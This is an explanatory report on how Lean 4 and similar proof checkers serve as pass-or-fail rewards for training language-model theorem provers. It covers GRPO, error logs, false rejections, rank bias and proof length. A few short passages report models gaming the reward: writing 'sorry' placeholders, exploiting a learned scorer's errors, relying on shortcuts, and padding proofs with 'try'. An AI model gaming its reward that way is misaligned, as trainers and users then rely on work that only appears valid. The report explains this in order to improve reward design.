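# The limits of Lean 4 and other theorem provers as reward sources for training language models

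## How a proof checker is turned into a training reward

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a formal language that a machine can check. Leonardo de Moura launched the project at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the current version is Lean 4. According to the Lean reference manual, the aim was to combine the trust provided by a small logical core with the convenience of automated tools. Most Lean proofs use Mathlib, a large library of formal definitions and proved theorems.

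Developers of language models now also run Lean on proofs that a model has written, and they use the result, pass or fail, to decide which kinds of proof the model should produce more often. Whether this is a good way to teach a model mathematics depends on what Lean checks and how the training method uses the result. A very small theorem can illustrate both.

### One theorem, from text to verdict

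For any real numbers a and b, a² + b² ≥ 2ab. The ordinary proof takes a line: a² − 2ab + b² equals (a − b)², a square is never negative, and moving 2ab to the other side gives the claim. *Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* by Jeremy Avigad and Patrick Massot, contains the same argument in Lean. Written a little differently, and with a name added, it looks like this:

```lean
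theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  have h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b ≥ 0 := by
    rw [show a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b = (a - b) ^ 2 by ring]
    exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
  linarith
```

The first line holds the formal statement. It names the theorem, declares two real numbers, and states the claim after the colon. (Lean treats s ≥ t and t ≤ s as the same, though Mathlib prefers the second form.) Everything after `by` is the proof, which is made up of tactics. A tactic is a command that acts on the current goal, the statement still to be proved, and either closes it or changes it into other goals.

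The proof starts with one goal, the theorem itself. The `have` line opens a second goal, a² + b² − 2ab ≥ 0, which the indented block proves. In that block, `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, confirms that the left side equals (a − b)², and `rw` replaces the left side with that square. Mathlib's theorem that squares are non-negative, `sq_nonneg`, then finishes the block. Lean returns to the original goal, where the new fact is available as h. The tactic `linarith` proves this goal by linear arithmetic, treating a², ab and b² as three unknowns. *Basics* points out that finding h is the only step that requires cleverness.

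Lean turns this text into a verdict in stages. A parser converts the characters into a syntax tree. Then the elaborator fills in everything the user left out. It expands the notation, works out that the "2" here is a real number, and runs the tactics one by one. If a tactic fails, the elaborator records an error in a message log. If there are no errors, it produces a proof term, which users rarely look at. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes the proof term as a data structure that encodes the entire argument from axioms to conclusion.

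The proof term goes to the kernel, the small program that makes the final check. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel computes the proof term's type and tests whether it matches the type the user declared, once definitions are unfolded. For the theorem above, the declared type is "for all real a and b, a² + b² ≥ 2ab". *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a claimed proof is valid.

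The official kernel is a small C++ program, and the Lean manual lists independent re-implementations in Rust and in Lean itself. Tactics are numerous and complicated, and users add their own. A bug in a tactic such as `linarith` does not make a false theorem pass, because the tactic only produces a proof term, which the kernel still has to check. Proofs written by a language model are checked the same way, so nobody needs to trust the tactic or model that wrote a proof, as long as the checker itself has no exploitable bugs.

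### Checking a proof and finding one

Lean checks proofs but does not search for them, apart from routine steps of the kind that `ring` and `linarith` cover. Programs that search for proofs are called automated provers, and they are an older branch of artificial intelligence. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the traditional approach, which states the theorem in first-order logic, a comparatively simple formal language, and applies search and decision procedures to it. Such provers scale poorly to complex theorems, and people often cannot read their proofs. In the systems this report covers, a language model searches for proofs and Lean checks them, so the "prover" in a name like DeepSeek-Prover is the model.

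Other proof assistants give much the same kind of result as Lean. According to the Rocq documentation, tactics in Rocq, formerly called Coq, also build a term that a kernel type-checks. Isabelle passes every inference through a small trusted core. SMT solvers, which are automated provers for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and similar theories, can return more information. Given the negation of a claim, a solver can confirm the claim, return a counterexample or return "unknown", whereas a failed Lean proof doesn't show whether the theorem is false or only the proof is bad.

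Lean also needs proofs to be written in its own language. Any mathematics student would accept the one-line prose proof about (a − b)², but pasting it into a Lean file produces a syntax error. In *Towards Large Formal Reasoning Models with Reinforcement Learning*, a talk on the Kimina-Prover model, Li says, as most people in the field do, that humans verify informal proofs and Lean verifies formal ones.

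Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that proof assistants allow no ambiguity, implicit assumptions or omitted details, whereas language models reason in prose by heuristics, approximations and guesses. The mathematics magazine *Plus* gives the expansion of (a + b)² as a small example. On paper, it is a chain of equalities that needs no annotation. In the Lean version, the writer first looks up the library theorems that justify the steps, including the facts that x² is x times x and that the order of multiplication does not matter. Formal proofs can also be short. The tactic `ring` does the entire expansion in one word, but somebody has to know that `ring` exists and applies here, and the written proof does not include that knowledge.

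### From verdict to reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running it draws one. Ordinary training makes existing text more probable, which for theorem proving means teaching the model to imitate known proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several attempts of its own, a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more probable and low-reward attempts less probable. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, because the scoring program only needs to recognise one.

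With Lean as the scoring program, the usual reward is about as simple as a reward can be. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, write x for a theorem and y for a candidate proof and define

$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ proves } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With a binary reward, an attempt earns 1 if Lean accepts it under the conditions the trainers set, and 0 otherwise. Lean gives a warning, not an error, when a user writes `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so the reward script has to count such files as failures or the model will learn to write `sorry`. Trainers also limit how long Lean can spend checking each attempt. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) sets the limit at 15 seconds, so a correct proof that takes 16 seconds to check would earn 0.

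A reward of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the algorithm how far to move the model. Passing an easy theorem is unremarkable; passing one that nearly always defeats the model is worth reinforcing strongly. An older method, proximal policy optimization or PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model will do and measures each attempt against the prediction. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same theorem and measures each against the rest:

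$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

G is the number of attempts in the group, y_i is the i-th attempt, and r_i is its reward, R(x, y_i). "Mean" is the average reward in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. The result, A_i, is the advantage of attempt i. The algorithm makes an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly. Implementations differ slightly. *OR Else* (2026) adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero, and notes that conventions for computing the standard deviation vary.

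Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a theorem and 4 of them pass. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation (dividing by 32) is about 0.33. Each passing proof gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failing one about −0.38. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +5.6, because rarer successes get more weight. When every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

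The algorithm then divides the probability of each attempt under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced it, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It caps the benefit of moving the ratio far in one update, and a separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from a fixed reference version. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. In a proof, a line with a good idea therefore receives the same advantage as a line with a typing error.

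The scale of training varies considerably. Ren and colleagues drew 256 theorems per training step and sampled 32 proofs for each, so Lean had to check 8,192 proofs per step, each up to 32,768 tokens long. They chose theorems that were hard for the model but solvable. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* used groups of only 4 proofs per theorem.

### Why trainers want this reward

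Proof checkers are attractive as a reward source partly because checking a proof takes little compute. In one round of their work, Lin and colleagues had a model write 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million formal statements, and checking them all took 10 hours on 8,000 processors. That is a lot of hardware, but it works out at roughly ten seconds of one processor's time per proof, far less time than a human expert would need to judge one.

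No one has to label the data. Training requires theorem statements but not their proofs, and a language model can produce these statements in bulk by translating ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Hubert and colleagues turned about 1 million problems into some 80 million formal ones this way. Many of the translations were presumably poor, but their system could still learn from proving or disproving them, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement.

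The main reason, though, is the guarantee that a proof Lean accepts is valid. Written mathematics can instead be scored by comparing final answers with known solutions, which does not test the reasoning, or by having another model judge the steps. Hubert et al. describe the systems that make such comparisons as not fully trustworthy. A learned scorer makes mistakes, and a model under training will tend to find them, since a wrong proof that scores well earns the same reward as a right one. Lean's kernel applies fixed logical rules, so it has no learned judgment to exploit. He et al. even call formal theorem proving a domain with "a perfect verifier".

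Lean checks whether a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people usually care whether that statement means what they think it means. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a November 2026 tutorial by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, warns mathematicians that a Lean certificate does not show this. With 80 million machine-translated statements, nobody is reading them all to check their meaning.

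### The systems trained this way

Lin and colleagues trace the use of language models with proof assistants to work by Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever in 2020. Much of what followed used expert iteration, a simpler relative of reinforcement learning. The model generates proofs, the checker filters out those that fail, the model is trained to imitate the rest, and the process repeats. Goedel-Prover, from February 2025, was trained mainly in this way, over eight rounds. Its developers also tried adding reinforcement learning, which raised scores by a few percentage points on miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, but they found that the resulting models relied on shortcuts. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) made reinforcement learning part of the main training method and also trained the model to repair its proofs using Lean's error messages.

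The clearest case of GRPO with a binary reward is the DeepSeek-Prover series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used it in version 1.5 in 2024 and version 2 in April 2025. The reward for version 2 was not purely binary early in training, when Ren and colleagues added a penalty for proofs that departed from the model's own plan. They report that this improved accuracy on complex theorems. Kimina-Prover, which the Numina and Kimi teams also released in April 2025, relied on reinforcement learning with Lean too.

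Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the best known of these systems, used a different reward. AlphaProof proposes one tactic at a time, guided by a search over possible continuations, and receives a reward of −1 for each tactic until the proof is complete. A ten-step proof with no branches scores −10 and a five-step proof −5, which favours short proofs. AlphaProof still gets no credit for a promising start. DeepMind's entry at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, built around AlphaProof, solved three of the five non-geometry problems and, together with a separate geometry system, reached the score of a silver medallist.

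### Two complaints

The first complaint about this kind of reward is that it doesn't distinguish a nearly correct proof from a hopeless one. Suppose a model trying to prove the theorem from the beginning finds h, the one clever step, but writes (a + b)² where it needed (a − b)². The tactic `ring` fails and the reward is 0. Another attempt tries to prove that a ≤ b, which is false in general and wouldn't help anyway. Its reward is also 0. A teacher would give the first attempt nearly full credit and the second little or none.

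The second complaint is that Lean cannot check proofs written in ordinary language. The written proof of the same theorem is correct and complete by any normal standard, but someone must translate it into Lean before it can be checked, and the result then applies only to the translation. Nearly all of the world's mathematics has yet to be translated. Hubert and colleagues estimate that people have formalized many orders of magnitude fewer problems by hand in Lean than are available in natural language.

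## Why different mistakes get the same failing verdict

A binary reward gives a proof with a sign error the same score as one built on a hopeless idea, for two reasons. First, formal correctness has no degrees, so Lean's kernel cannot give partial credit. Second, Lean produces much other information about a failed proof, but the usual reward does not use it.

### Formal correctness has no degrees

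The kernel checks whether the proof term's type matches the declared type, and the result is either yes or no. A term that proves a² + b² ≥ −2ab is a valid proof of a different theorem, and the kernel does not measure how close that theorem is to the intended one.

It isn't obvious how to measure the size of a mistake. Changing one character in a² + b² ≥ 2ab, from ≥ to >, makes the statement false, because the two sides are equal whenever a = b, while adding one character, a minus sign in front of 2ab, leaves it true.

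Counting the valid steps in a proof works no better. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a "proof" of any statement can consist of one invalid step that introduces a contradiction, followed by only valid steps. In the extreme case, the whole proof is a single `sorry`, so every statement, true or false, has a "proof" with only one gap.

Most failures occur in the parser or the elaborator anyway, before the kernel has a complete proof term to check.

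### Three attempts that all score 0

Suppose a model makes three attempts at a² + b² ≥ 2ab. The first has the right idea but gets a sign wrong in expanding (a − b)²:

```lean
theorem attempt_A (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  have h : a ^ 2 + 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 ≥ 0 := by
    have e : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 + 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
    rw [← e]
    exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
  linarith
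```

The equation e is false, because its middle term should be −2ab. The tactic `ring` cannot prove it, and Lean reports an unsolved goal, an equation whose two sides differ in the sign of one term. Lean then continues as if e held, so that users can see several errors at once, and it reports no further errors in the indented block. The inequality h is true, but the theorem does not follow from it by linear arithmetic, so the last line also fails. Both errors come from the same mistake, and changing + to − in front of `2 * a * b` in the h and e lines repairs the whole proof.

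The second attempt rests on a false claim:

```lean
theorem attempt_B (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  have h : a = b := by linarith
  rw [h]
  linarith
```

The proof assumes that a and b are equal, which would make both sides 2b² and the theorem trivial. Nothing justifies this assumption, so `linarith` fails on the first line and Lean reports one error. The other two lines pass, but the proof depends on the assumption, so there is nothing to repair.

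In the third attempt, the mathematics is sound:

```lean
theorem attempt_C (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ≥ 2 * a * b := by
  have h : (a - b) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := Real.square_nonneg (a - b)
  have e : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith
```

Suppose a proof's only error is citing `Real.square_nonneg`, a name that doesn't exist in Mathlib. Lean reports an unknown name and the attempt fails, although the proof would pass with `sq_nonneg`, Mathlib's name for the same fact. This is a false rejection, meaning a failing verdict on an attempt whose mathematics is right.

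All three attempts earn a reward of 0.

### What Lean reports besides the verdict

Lean returns a log of messages for each file it checks. Each message has a severity (error, warning or information), a position by line and column, and a text. For an "unsolved goals" error, the text lists each goal still open and the facts available at that point. For a type mismatch, it gives the type Lean found and the type it expected. Lean also reports a timeout when a proof uses up its allowance of heartbeats, Lean's unit of computing effort, but a timeout doesn't show whether the mathematics is right.

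*Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) sorts failures into ten categories, including unreadable syntax, open goals, arithmetic tactics that could not finish, and names that don't exist. Another category covers proofs that continue after closing every goal. These proofs have already established the theorem but fail because of an extra line at the end.

The usual training program only checks whether the log contains an error and discards the rest. *MathlibLemma* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for an evaluation pipeline. A proof passes if the log contains no message of severity "error" and the model's code contains no placeholders or new axioms. A file with one error therefore gets the same result as a file with forty. After a failure, the pipeline does put the messages into the prompt for the model's next try.

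Trainers choose to reduce the prover's log to a single pass-or-fail bit when they design the reward. They could use any other function of the log, and some have used the position of the first error.

The discarded messages can help a model that reads them. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MathAdv*, on a benchmark of 298 formal statements from 13 areas of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. They returned Lean's error messages to two models for up to three turns under a fixed total budget of attempts. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 9.06% to 13.75%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 5.00% to 7.50%. The messages helped most with local errors of syntax and elaboration. Once the models had fixed those, many proofs still failed because the strategy was wrong or incomplete.

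*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain for the same model. The benchmark has 1,000 proof targets adapted from textbooks on optimization, numerical linear algebra and numerical analysis. GPT-5.4 solved 11.70% of the problems within 32 attempts, and 44.00% when it worked as an agent that could run Lean and read its messages. The agent could also search the library, and it used about 1.96 million tokens per problem, compared with 0.26 to 0.70 million for the models without tools. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from reading Lean's messages.

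### Why the messages do not grade the mistake

It is hard to give failed proofs partial credit by scoring the log, with higher scores for fewer errors, milder errors or a later first error. Of the three attempts above, the near miss, A, has two errors, while the hopeless attempt, B, has one. The type of error doesn't separate them either, since B's only error and A's second are both `linarith` failures. The position of the error doesn't separate B from C, since each has its only error on the first line of the proof and everything after it passes.

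A proof that fails late isn't necessarily better than one that fails early. A model can write thirty correct lines that reduce a theorem to a false claim, then fail on line 31. Another can misname a lemma on line 1 of an otherwise correct proof.

Yuan and colleagues give a real example where no error message concerns the main mistake. The task is to prove that x¹³ has order 3, given that x is an element of a cyclic group of order 15 and exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal. GPT-5.4 planned to show that x³ = 1, but in the case x³ = x⁵ its calculation gives only x² = 1, so the proof fails there.

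Lean returned three errors: an extra argument to a library theorem, an unsolved final goal, and a syntax error on the line where the attempted proof of x³ = 1 begins. The parser stopped before it reached the mathematical mistake.

The mix of errors also depends on which model writes the proofs. *Magenta* (2026) compares two provers, Leanstral and OpenAI's Codex, on the same 30 problems from the 2026 AIME, an American school competition. In Codex's failed rounds, 45.92% of the errors were type mismatches and 30.28% were tactic failures or open goals. For Leanstral, 63.78% were tactic failures or open goals, and the breakdown lists no type mismatches. A reward that punished type mismatches more heavily would largely punish Codex's way of writing Lean.

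Distinguishing mathematical errors from Lean coding errors usually takes a reader who understands both subjects. *LeanCat* (2025), a category theory benchmark, reports this kind of review of failed proofs. In one attempt, the model had to show that something exists but chose an empty category, which contains nothing, so no change to the Lean code could have saved the proof. In another, the code broke Lean's rules before the mathematics could be checked, and the underlying idea may have been sound.

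### How often each kind of failure occurs

Library errors are very common in published breakdowns, though the breakdowns count different things. *Construction-Verification* (2026) reports a manual classification of 3,189 error messages from DeepSeek-R1, of which 1,512 involved theorems or definitions that do not exist. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which covers software verification, counts only the first message for each theorem that Gemini-3-Pro never proved. In one of its two settings, 146 of 296 messages were for unknown names. Both shares are about half, but a proof that uses one invented name ten times can add ten messages to the first kind of count and at most one to the second.

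Long and colleagues examined failed proofs and allowed more than one cause for each failure. The proofs came from ordinary language models, which had 32 attempts per problem, and from two agents, M2F and Aristotle, which worked with Lean for up to eight hours on each of 200 problems. M2F solved 143 of the 200 and Aristotle solved 125.

| Cause of failure | Language models | M2F (57 failures) | Aristotle (75 failures) |
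|---|---|---|---|
| Library use and missing library results | 72.6% | 31 (54.4%) | 38 (50.7%) |
| Types and formal representation | 50.8% | 26 (45.6%) | 29 (38.7%) |
| Organizing and controlling a long proof | 71.5% | 39 (68.4%) | 52 (69.3%) |

The first row includes invented names, misused theorems, and cases where Mathlib lacks a result that the proof needs. The second covers errors such as mismatched matrix dimensions or a number of one type where Lean requires another. The third is the closest to a mathematical failure and includes proofs without the necessary intermediate lemmas, abandoned branches, and arguments that become inconsistent over many steps. The agents have fewer problems with the library than the plain models do, but nearly as much trouble with long proofs.

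A model can fail in either of the first two rows even when its mathematical argument is correct, and many of these models probably had a correct argument. They reached 70.0% to 83.8% accuracy on the same benchmark with a single attempt in ordinary language, but each passed Lean on fewer than 20% of the problems, even with 32 attempts.

Yuan and colleagues describe four recurring patterns, without counting them:

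- The proof is incomplete. It may establish only a weaker statement, skip a case or treat the hard step as done.
- The model picks a valid tactic that cannot do the job. In the cyclic group problem, GPT-5.4 used `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, where it had to reason about divisibility.
- The model invents the name of a library result.
- The proof repeats itself without progress. One DeepSeek prover kept applying a command that swaps the two sides of an equation.

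Even mistakes of the same kind vary in seriousness. An incomplete proof may be missing a routine case or the only difficult step in the theorem.

The best evidence on false rejections comes from *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 100 algebra problems at the level of honours or graduate courses. Mathematicians judged the written proof that each model produced before its Lean version. DeepSeek-R1's written proofs were correct for 71 of the problems, but none of its Lean proofs passed, even with 64 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, trained with Lean as the reward, wrote correct proofs for 39 problems and solved 3 in Lean.

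Experts in Lean then examined the failed formal versions of the correct written proofs, 71 from DeepSeek-R1 and 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Invented or misused library results appeared in 70 of R1's versions and 35 of Prover-V2's. Mistakes with Lean's syntax, types and proof structure were about as common, appearing in 70 and 36. Only 3 of Prover-V2's versions, and none of R1's, departed from the written reasoning. These are the same kind of failure as attempt C. Both models date from 2025, and the results for M2F and Aristotle suggest that newer systems can avoid many such errors when they can work with Lean for several hours.

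### A failed proof does not show that the theorem is false

A reward of 0 means only that an attempt failed. After a long run of zeros, people may conclude that the theorem can't be proved as stated, especially if a language model wrote the formal statement and nobody has checked it. Liu and colleagues tested how wrong that conclusion would be.

GPT-5.1 proposed routine facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib lacks. Filtering left 4,028 formal statements. Seven model configurations together proved about 37% of them, with two rounds of repair allowed for each proof. Experts, who could freely use Mathlib, search tools and AI assistance, then tried to prove a sample of 138 statements that every model had failed on. They proved 107 (78%).

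Of the remaining 31 statements, 25 lacked a necessary hypothesis, such as that a set is nonempty or a function is integrable. Five were false as stated, and one looked true but needed much preparatory work in Lean. A second audit sampled statements differently and gave a similar result, with the experts proving 79 of 94. So most of the sampled statements were true theorems that the models could not prove, and the zeros did not distinguish them from the defective ones.

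To show that a statement is false, somebody has to prove its negation, and Lean can check that proof like any other. The strict version of the inequality fails, for instance, when a = b = 1:

```lean
theorem strict_is_false : ¬ ∀ a b : ℝ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 > 2 * a * b := by
  intro h
  have := h 1 1
  norm_num at this
```

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∀ means "for all". The negation must apply to the whole statement, including "for all a and b". Negating only the inequality would give the claim that a² + b² ≤ 2ab for all real a and b, which is also false. *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses the same construction to try to disprove statements that its provers could not solve. Its example is the statement that any natural number equal to 4 is prime.

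If a model can also try to prove a statement's negation, the statement can end up proved, disproved or undecided. A model under pressure to produce something may mistake an undecided statement for a disproved one. The prompt in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) allows disproofs but tells the model to attempt one only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous proof of the negation. It calls "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy.

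The three-way status also helps in deciding what to train on. Hubert and colleagues list a "disprove rate" of 50% among the settings for AlphaProof's main training. Statements that the system classes as interesting have a weight of 1.0, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones 0. A badly translated problem can therefore drop out of training once AlphaProof has refuted it.

Counterexamples can also distinguish some failures inside a proof. The claim in attempt B that a = b for all real numbers is false when a = 0 and b = 1. The equation in attempt A is false when a = b = 1, since one side is then 0 and the other is 4. The claim behind the missing lemma in attempt C is true, so it has no counterexample. A search for counterexamples would therefore separate C from A and B, but it would not show that A contains a minor mistake while B's approach cannot lead to a proof.

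Some tools, such as `nitpick` for Isabelle and `plausible` for Lean, search for counterexamples automatically. According to *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), such tools often rely on random testing or on solvers, which struggle with more complex logic. Li and colleagues instead trained language models to propose counterexamples and prove in Lean that they work.

The training problems were made by removing one hypothesis from each of a set of provable theorems. For example, the theorem that x² ≥ x if x > 0 and x ≥ 1 becomes false without x ≥ 1, since x = 1/2 is a counterexample. Any counterexample must violate the missing hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. This gives Lean a second and usually easier target to check, that some x does not satisfy x ≥ 1.

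A candidate earned 0.8 if the model proved the main target and 0.2 if it proved the easier one. The total could be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, although each check was still pass or fail. Li and colleagues used these totals to weight the examples that the model learned to imitate. After this training, the model solved about 49% of held-out problems at the first attempt, compared with 43% when only the main target counted.

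The model can get the extra credit for a wrong candidate, because Lean checks only that some counterexample exists, and the proof may use a different number from the one the model proposed. If the model proposes x = 2 in the example above but its proof uses 1/2, the proof passes and the model still gets credit for the wrong candidate.

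## What a pass-or-fail reward does to training

With a binary reward, GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. On hard theorems, most groups contain only failed attempts.

### How often a group teaches anything

Suppose each attempt at a theorem passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all pass with probability p^G, which leaves

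$$P(\text{mixed group}) = 1 - (1 - p)^G - p^G.$$

| Chance p that one attempt passes | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 47.4% |

If a model proves a theorem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 8 is mixed only about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, under 1% of groups of 8 are mixed. The last row shows that the model learns just as rarely from theorems it nearly always proves.

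Larger groups make it more likely that training uses a given theorem, but they don't reduce the average number of attempts per success, which is 100 at p = 0.01 whatever the group size. At that pass rate, getting one mixed group takes an average of about 104 attempts with groups of 8 and about 135 with groups of 64.

A pass-or-fail verdict carries a full bit of information only if passing and failing are equally likely. If the probability of passing is 0.01, the verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, even if the proof runs to thousands of tokens.

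PPO and related methods can learn from a group of attempts that all fail, because a failure still has a negative advantage if the network that predicts the model's success had predicted a pass. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a method of this kind to train a prover at the Chinese company ByteDance. The benefit is limited on hard theorems, because after enough failures the network predicts failure and the next failure has an advantage close to zero.

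### What happens to a near miss

Suppose one attempt in a group of eight passes. As with 4 passes in 32, the passing proof has an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, because only the share q of passes matters:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

Replacing the rewards 1 and 0 with +1 and −1 changes nothing, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the spread.

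Suppose the seven failures include attempts A (a sign error), B (a hopeless assumption) and C (a wrong library name) from the previous section. All three get −0.38, so training makes every token of A and C less likely, including the good ones, exactly as strongly as it does for B.

A near miss can fare even worse on an easy theorem. If attempt C is the only failure among eight attempts, its advantage is −2.65. The model should learn not to invent library names, but the penalty also applies to the rest of the argument, which is correct.

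Good steps in failed proofs get some indirect credit. The line `exact sq_nonneg (a - b)` gets −0.38 in attempt A but +2.65 in the standard proof of the theorem, while the false claim that a = b appears only in failures. Over many groups, training tends to favour the steps that passing proofs contain. This can't help if the model produces only near misses.

### Training favours proofs that were already likely

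A binary reward also gives common and rare proofs the same credit when both pass. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He and colleagues studied how GRPO then treats each kind. They trained an early DeepSeek prover, which had previously learned only by imitation, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 held-out theorems.

Training clearly improved the success rate with up to 16 attempts per theorem. With hundreds of attempts, however, the trained model solved fewer theorems than the model it started from. It had become more reliable on theorems it could already prove, but could no longer prove some that the original model had solved only rarely.

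To improve pass@k for large k, training has to make rare correct proofs more likely. If one attempt passes with probability p, at least one of k attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose training multiplies p by 1.2, roughly the most that one update encourages under the cap in He and colleagues' simplified model. For a theorem with p = 1/2, the success rate with one attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but with 512 attempts it was already almost 100%. For a theorem with p = 1/512, the success rate with one attempt barely changes, but with 512 attempts it rises from about 63% to 70%.

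He and colleagues tested this on the first 800 training problems. They ranked each group's attempts by their probability under the original model, then looked at which correct ones had become more likely after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of correct proofs near the top of the ranking and almost never raised it for those at the bottom, a pattern they call rank bias.

The GRPO formula doesn't require this bias. If anything, it should favour rare proofs, since raising a small probability by 20% takes less total probability than raising a large one by 20%. He and colleagues suspect the bias comes from the optimizer, which turns the formula into changes to the model's parameters. They found the same bias in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and no mathematics, so it isn't peculiar to Lean.

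Their correction reduces the reward for passing proofs that were already likely:

$$r_i = R(x, y_i)\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right)$$

The most likely attempt has the lowest rank. If it passes, it receives a reward of about 0.75, while the least likely attempt receives nearly 1 if it passes. A failed proof still receives 0, and training still skips groups whose rewards were all equal before the adjustment. A second change is to update the model twice on each batch. The first update can push likely proofs up to the cap, so the second acts on the rare ones.

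| Method | Training problems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

These counts come from a single pass through the training problems, so the model attempted each problem before training on it. The three modified versions also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. In a separate run, that penalty alone stopped the decline at large k but brought no substantial gain. The reward for unlikely proofs slightly lowered the success rate with one or two attempts.

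In a larger run with both changes, the new model reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the original model and 87.5% for the version that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. On miniF2F, the new model scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's scored 51.2%. The correction changes which proofs the model learns from, but there is little evidence that it produces a better prover overall.

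Other provers show a similar pattern. When Lin and colleagues added GRPO to Goedel-Prover, its score on miniF2F rose from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. Its proofs also used the tactic `try` about three times as often. `try` runs another tactic and continues whether or not it works, so adding it often neither breaks a proof nor helps it. A passing proof full of unnecessary commands earns the same reward as one without them.

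### Correct proofs can be very long

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes the excessive length of machine-written proofs to training that rewards only correctness. Its main example is Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which takes 4,357 lines and has 16 times as many characters as the version in ordinary mathematical prose. Such proofs are hard for people to learn from and slow for Lean to check.

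Gu and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, to shorten proofs. It receives a valid proof x and writes another proof y of the same theorem. If y passes and is no longer than x, the reward is

$$R(x, y) = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|},$$

where |x| is the length of x in Lean tokens. Otherwise the reward is 0. A proof that is 40% shorter earns 0.4, so this reward does rank the proofs that pass. Lean decides whether a proof is valid, and a token counter supplies the rest.

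One proof-shortening system cut a proof that 22/7 − π equals a certain integral from 1,097 tokens to 76. The strongest results came from a version trained by expert iteration, which repeatedly shortened its own best output. It reduced proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. Seed-Prover's IMO proofs shrank by about half. A model trained on the shortened proofs scored 2% higher on miniF2F than one trained on the originals.

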